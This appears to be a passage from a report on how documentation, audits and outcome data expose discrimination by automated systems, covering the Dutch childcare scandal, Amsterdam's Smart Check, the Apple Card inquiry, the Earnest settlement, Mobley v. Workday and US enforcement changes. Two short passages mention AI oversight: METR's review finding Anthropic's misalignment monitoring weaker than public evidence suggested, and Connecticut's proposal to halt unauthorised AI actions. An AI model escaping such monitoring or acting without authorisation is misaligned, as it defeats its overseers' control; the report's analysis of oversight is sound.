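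Connecticut, one of the pilot states, has proposed requirements that go beyond answering questions. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that insurers would have to keep testing the AI they use to price policies and handle claims, and have a way to halt any unauthorised action by an AI system. Continuing tests could detect a model that became discriminatory after an update, which a one-time questionnaire would miss.

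### What a reviewer learns from withheld material

A review of an AI risk report shows why access to unpublished material matters. The AI company Anthropic publishes reports on whether its models could cause catastrophic harm, but leaves some material out of the public versions. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, read the internal version of the August 2026 report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) concludes, as a best guess, that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. But the withheld examples led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

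The reviewers worked only from that internal report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review, although it made no redactions. For a second review, METR had much wider access to the company's data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds.

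The two reviews show that withheld material can change a reader's mind even when the public version's conclusion is largely right. They covered only one company's report, so they can't show how often this happens, and neither concerned discrimination. An examiner who read only a lender's public model card might similarly misjudge how well the lender monitors its decisions.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

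The Dutch tax authority pays parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of errors, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. If they found a fault, sometimes just a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, the authority often reclaimed the whole year's benefit. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros as a result.

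Almost nobody involved could see why the model had picked someone. A 2021 Amnesty International study reported that officials received an applicant's risk score without any reasons for it. Many parents never learned what they had supposedly done wrong. When some asked for their files, the authority sent them pages that were almost entirely blacked out.

Complaints and journalism exposed the scandal. The national ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of more than 200 families in 2017, and reporters from the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL pursued the story from 2018. The Dutch data protection authority then obtained the tax authority's records and reported in July 2020 that the model had discriminated by using whether applicants were Dutch citizens as a risk indicator.

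A parliamentary committee concluded that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned in January 2021. The state promised at least €30,000 to each parent it had wronged, and the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

Published documentation might have helped a great deal here, because a list of the model's inputs would have shown that it used citizenship. A journalist or lawyer could have seen the problem without any statistics. But only tax authority staff had that list until outside investigators eventually saw it, and they were investigating because families had been harmed.

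The scandal also involved problems outside the model that a complete model card would not have covered. Officials sometimes suspected everyone who used a particular childcare agency and stopped benefits for all of those parents at once. The authority and the courts read the law to mean that a small fault could cost a family a whole year's benefit.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot

Amsterdam knew about the national scandal when it built Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate for errors or fraud. The city tried hard to make the model fair. It chose an interpretable type of model with 15 inputs, left out nationality, sex and age, and paid outside consultants to review the work. It also consulted a council that represents benefit claimants, which opposed the project from the start.

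The city also documented the model and tested how it performed for different groups. The first tests showed that it wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship more often than Dutch citizens, although citizenship was not an input. The developers reweighted the training records until the gap had largely disappeared.

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on about 1,600 new applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens and women. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did without being any better at finding applications that needed investigation. The city abandoned the project later that year. *MIT Technology Review*, *Trouw* and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports reported this in 2025, after the city gave them unusually full access to its data.

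The city found the problem in outcome data, which it had because it had committed to testing and recording how the model treated each group. Of the five cases, this is the best example of documentation improving a decision before the harm spread. Even so, anyone writing an honest model card just before the pilot would have reported that the developers had found and corrected a bias. Only the results for new applicants showed that the correction didn't last.

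The remedy is also limited because applications went back to caseworkers, who are not guaranteed to treat applicants more fairly than a model would.

### New York's Apple Card inquiry

In November 2019, David Heinemeier Hansson, a software entrepreneur, complained on Twitter that his credit limit on Apple's new credit card was 20 times his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns, and he wrote that her credit score was better than his. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, set the limits.

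When the couple asked why their limits differed, customer service staff couldn't say, and Hansson understood them to be blaming the algorithm. Federal law didn't require an explanation, because a low limit that the customer accepts doesn't count as a refusal.

New York's Department of Financial Services investigated by reading the bank's policies and records and analysing the results for nearly 400,000 applicants in the state. In March 2021 it reported that men and women with similar credit characteristics had received similar outcomes, and that it had found no unlawful discrimination. When the department examined individual complaints, the bank could point to lawful factors such as income, existing debts and missed payments. Some customers had assumed that sharing money with a spouse entitled them to the same limit, but the bank had assessed each person separately.

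The department imposed no penalty but criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. Apple and Goldman Sachs took steps to explain decisions better, including a programme that told rejected applicants how they might qualify later.

This inquiry began after the bank explained a decision poorly, and outcome data resolved it. If the bank had told Hansson's wife which factors had lowered her limit, the couple might never have suspected sex discrimination. But a letter to one customer could not have shown that the bank treated women fairly in general, and the public would have had little reason to believe the bank's own assurance that it did.

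The department also compared only men and women with similar incomes and credit histories, so its finding does not show that men and women overall received equal limits. If women tend to have shorter credit histories because banks once lent mainly to their husbands, the comparison treats that difference as legitimate. This may be right in law but would not satisfy everyone who complained.

### The Massachusetts settlement with Earnest Operations

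Earnest Operations, a student loan company, used models to help decide who could borrow or refinance and on what terms. One input was the share of former students from the applicant's college who had defaulted on their loans. Two applicants with the same income and payment record could therefore get different results if they had attended different colleges. The Massachusetts attorney general said this put black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Earnest also had a rule that automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status.

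Like any other American lender, Earnest had to send refused applicants a notice explaining why. The attorney general alleged that some of these notices did not give accurate reasons. She also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact and had trained them partly on employees' earlier discretionary decisions.

In July 2025, Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, write policies for its use of AI, test its models for unfair results and report to the attorney general. No court ruled on the allegations.

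The company's internal records were central to this case because the state had to show which inputs the models used and which tests the company had skipped. The letters to applicants did not reveal the problem, and according to the state they sometimes obscured it. An applicant told that "the default rate at your college" had counted against her would have had good reason to consult a lawyer. When examining a credit model, it is worth asking about any input that describes a person's college or neighbourhood instead of her own conduct, whether or not the developer has calculated an impact ratio.

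### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday, which many large employers use to manage applications. Every employer rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), from the radio station Dayton's BIN 1340, cites a Reuters report that some of the rejections in the case came within hours. The plaintiffs think that suggests automated screening. They also argue that Mobley's CV could have signalled his race, because it names Morehouse College, one of the historically black colleges that featured in the audits of language models.

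Mobley had no general right to reasons from employers, and no document or explanation revealed the alleged discrimination. He had only a pattern of refusals and their timing. That was enough to start a lawsuit, but it is weak evidence of bias because even a fair system would reject most applicants many times. According to the plaintiffs, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made about 27 million job offers, or one for every 13 applications.

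Workday argues that it sells software and its customers make the decisions. The court has rejected part of that argument. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that Workday is not an "employment agency" because it does not recruit candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be the employers' "agent" if they had delegated to its tools the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. A developer could therefore be liable for discrimination even though someone else does the hiring.

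The judge dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate impact claims continue. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* lists race, disability and age as the grounds on which Mobley went forward. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a case database, records that in July 2025 the court extended that group to people whom employers had screened with HiredScore, another set of Workday AI tools.

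Workday then tried to end the age claim altogether. According to HR Dive, a trade publication, it argued that the federal age discrimination law protects existing employees but not job applicants from disparate impact, as two federal appeals courts have held. On 6 March 2026, the court issued an order on an attempt to have parts of the case dismissed. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* concludes from the order itself that it changed very little, although some commentators treated it as a landmark. CXM's *What the Workday Ruling Means for AI Hiring Discrimination* (2026) reports that on 22 June the judge again declined to dismiss the central claims.

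The most recent ruling concerns evidence and matters most for documentation. According to CDF Labor Law (2026), a firm that represents employers, the court held that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's internal tests for bias because the company's lawyers had put together the underlying data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday also did not have to produce applicant data that belonged to its customers under their contracts. But the court ordered Workday to hand over its filings about the race and sex of its own workforce, and remarked that even imperfect statistics have "at least some probative value".

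The ruling leaves the plaintiffs without the two records that could best show whether the tools discriminate. It also gives other developers a way to test their models without creating evidence against themselves. Developers would find it much harder to use privilege to avoid a law that required them to publish specific results, as New York City does for hiring tools, because privilege protects confidential legal advice, not figures that the law makes public.

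The gaps in the data now shape the arguments about whether the case can continue on behalf of a group. The plaintiffs asked the court in September 2026 to certify a class action. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a small news site that read the filings, Workday argues that:

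- there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of those 15,000 people;
- the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that the plaintiffs obtained do not include it;
- each customer decides which features to switch on and how to configure them;
- the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that did not.

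The last argument suggests comparing employers that use the features with those that don't, which could be quite informative with better data. Suppose, using invented figures, that employers without the features interviewed 20% of white applicants and 16% of black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.80. If the rates at employers with the features were 20% and 12%, the ratio would be 0.60, and there would be good reason to suspect the features. The comparison would not be conclusive, because the employers that switched the features on might differ in other ways. But anecdotes about rejection can't support or refute the argument, because most applications fail at both kinds of employer.

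A hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027. The court has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, and it has ordered no remedy. After nearly four years, the case has led to important rulings about who can be sued, but it has not produced public figures on how the tools treat different groups.

### Federal enforcement since 2025

Evidence of unequal outcomes helps a regulator only if it can act on them. In the United States, federal agencies have largely given up doing so. The main steps were:

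- **January 2025:** the EEOC began removing its guidance on AI and discrimination from its website. It had relied on such guidance when it supported Mobley against Workday, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.
- **April 2025:** President Trump ordered federal agencies, including the EEOC and the Justice Department, to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement as far as the law allows.
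- **July 2025:** the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact in lending.
- **September 2025:** the EEOC told its staff to close the remaining complaints that rested only on disparate impact.
- **December 2025:** the Justice Department repealed its rules against practices with discriminatory effects in programmes that it funds.
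- **2026:** the CFPB removed the effects test from its credit rules, and the Justice Department's lawyers questioned whether disparate-impact liability in employment is constitutional.

Earnest could have stopped using the college default rate for all applicants, so the administration's objection that liability for effects pushes companies to take race into account is not very persuasive here.

The change affects the inspection example, in which the regulator used informative filings to find 50 discriminatory systems. Suppose 40 of them caused unjustified disparities that nobody intended. A regulator that can act only on intentional discrimination would have a case against only the other ten, and would probably need emails or design records to prove intent.

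Workers suing over disparate impact must still take their complaint to the EEOC first, but once the agency closes the file, they can go to court on their own. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* predicted in 2025 that there would be few or no new federal cases of this kind and more from state agencies and private plaintiffs. The Massachusetts settlement, which came less than three months after the president's order, fits that prediction, though the state had begun its work earlier.

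Regulators can get evidence from a company's files more easily than private plaintiffs can. The EEOC can demand an employer's hiring records while it investigates a complaint, and a bank examiner can ask for every loan application without suing. In Mobley v. Workday, the plaintiff has had to argue in court over each set of records, and he still has no data on applicants' ages for his age discrimination claim.
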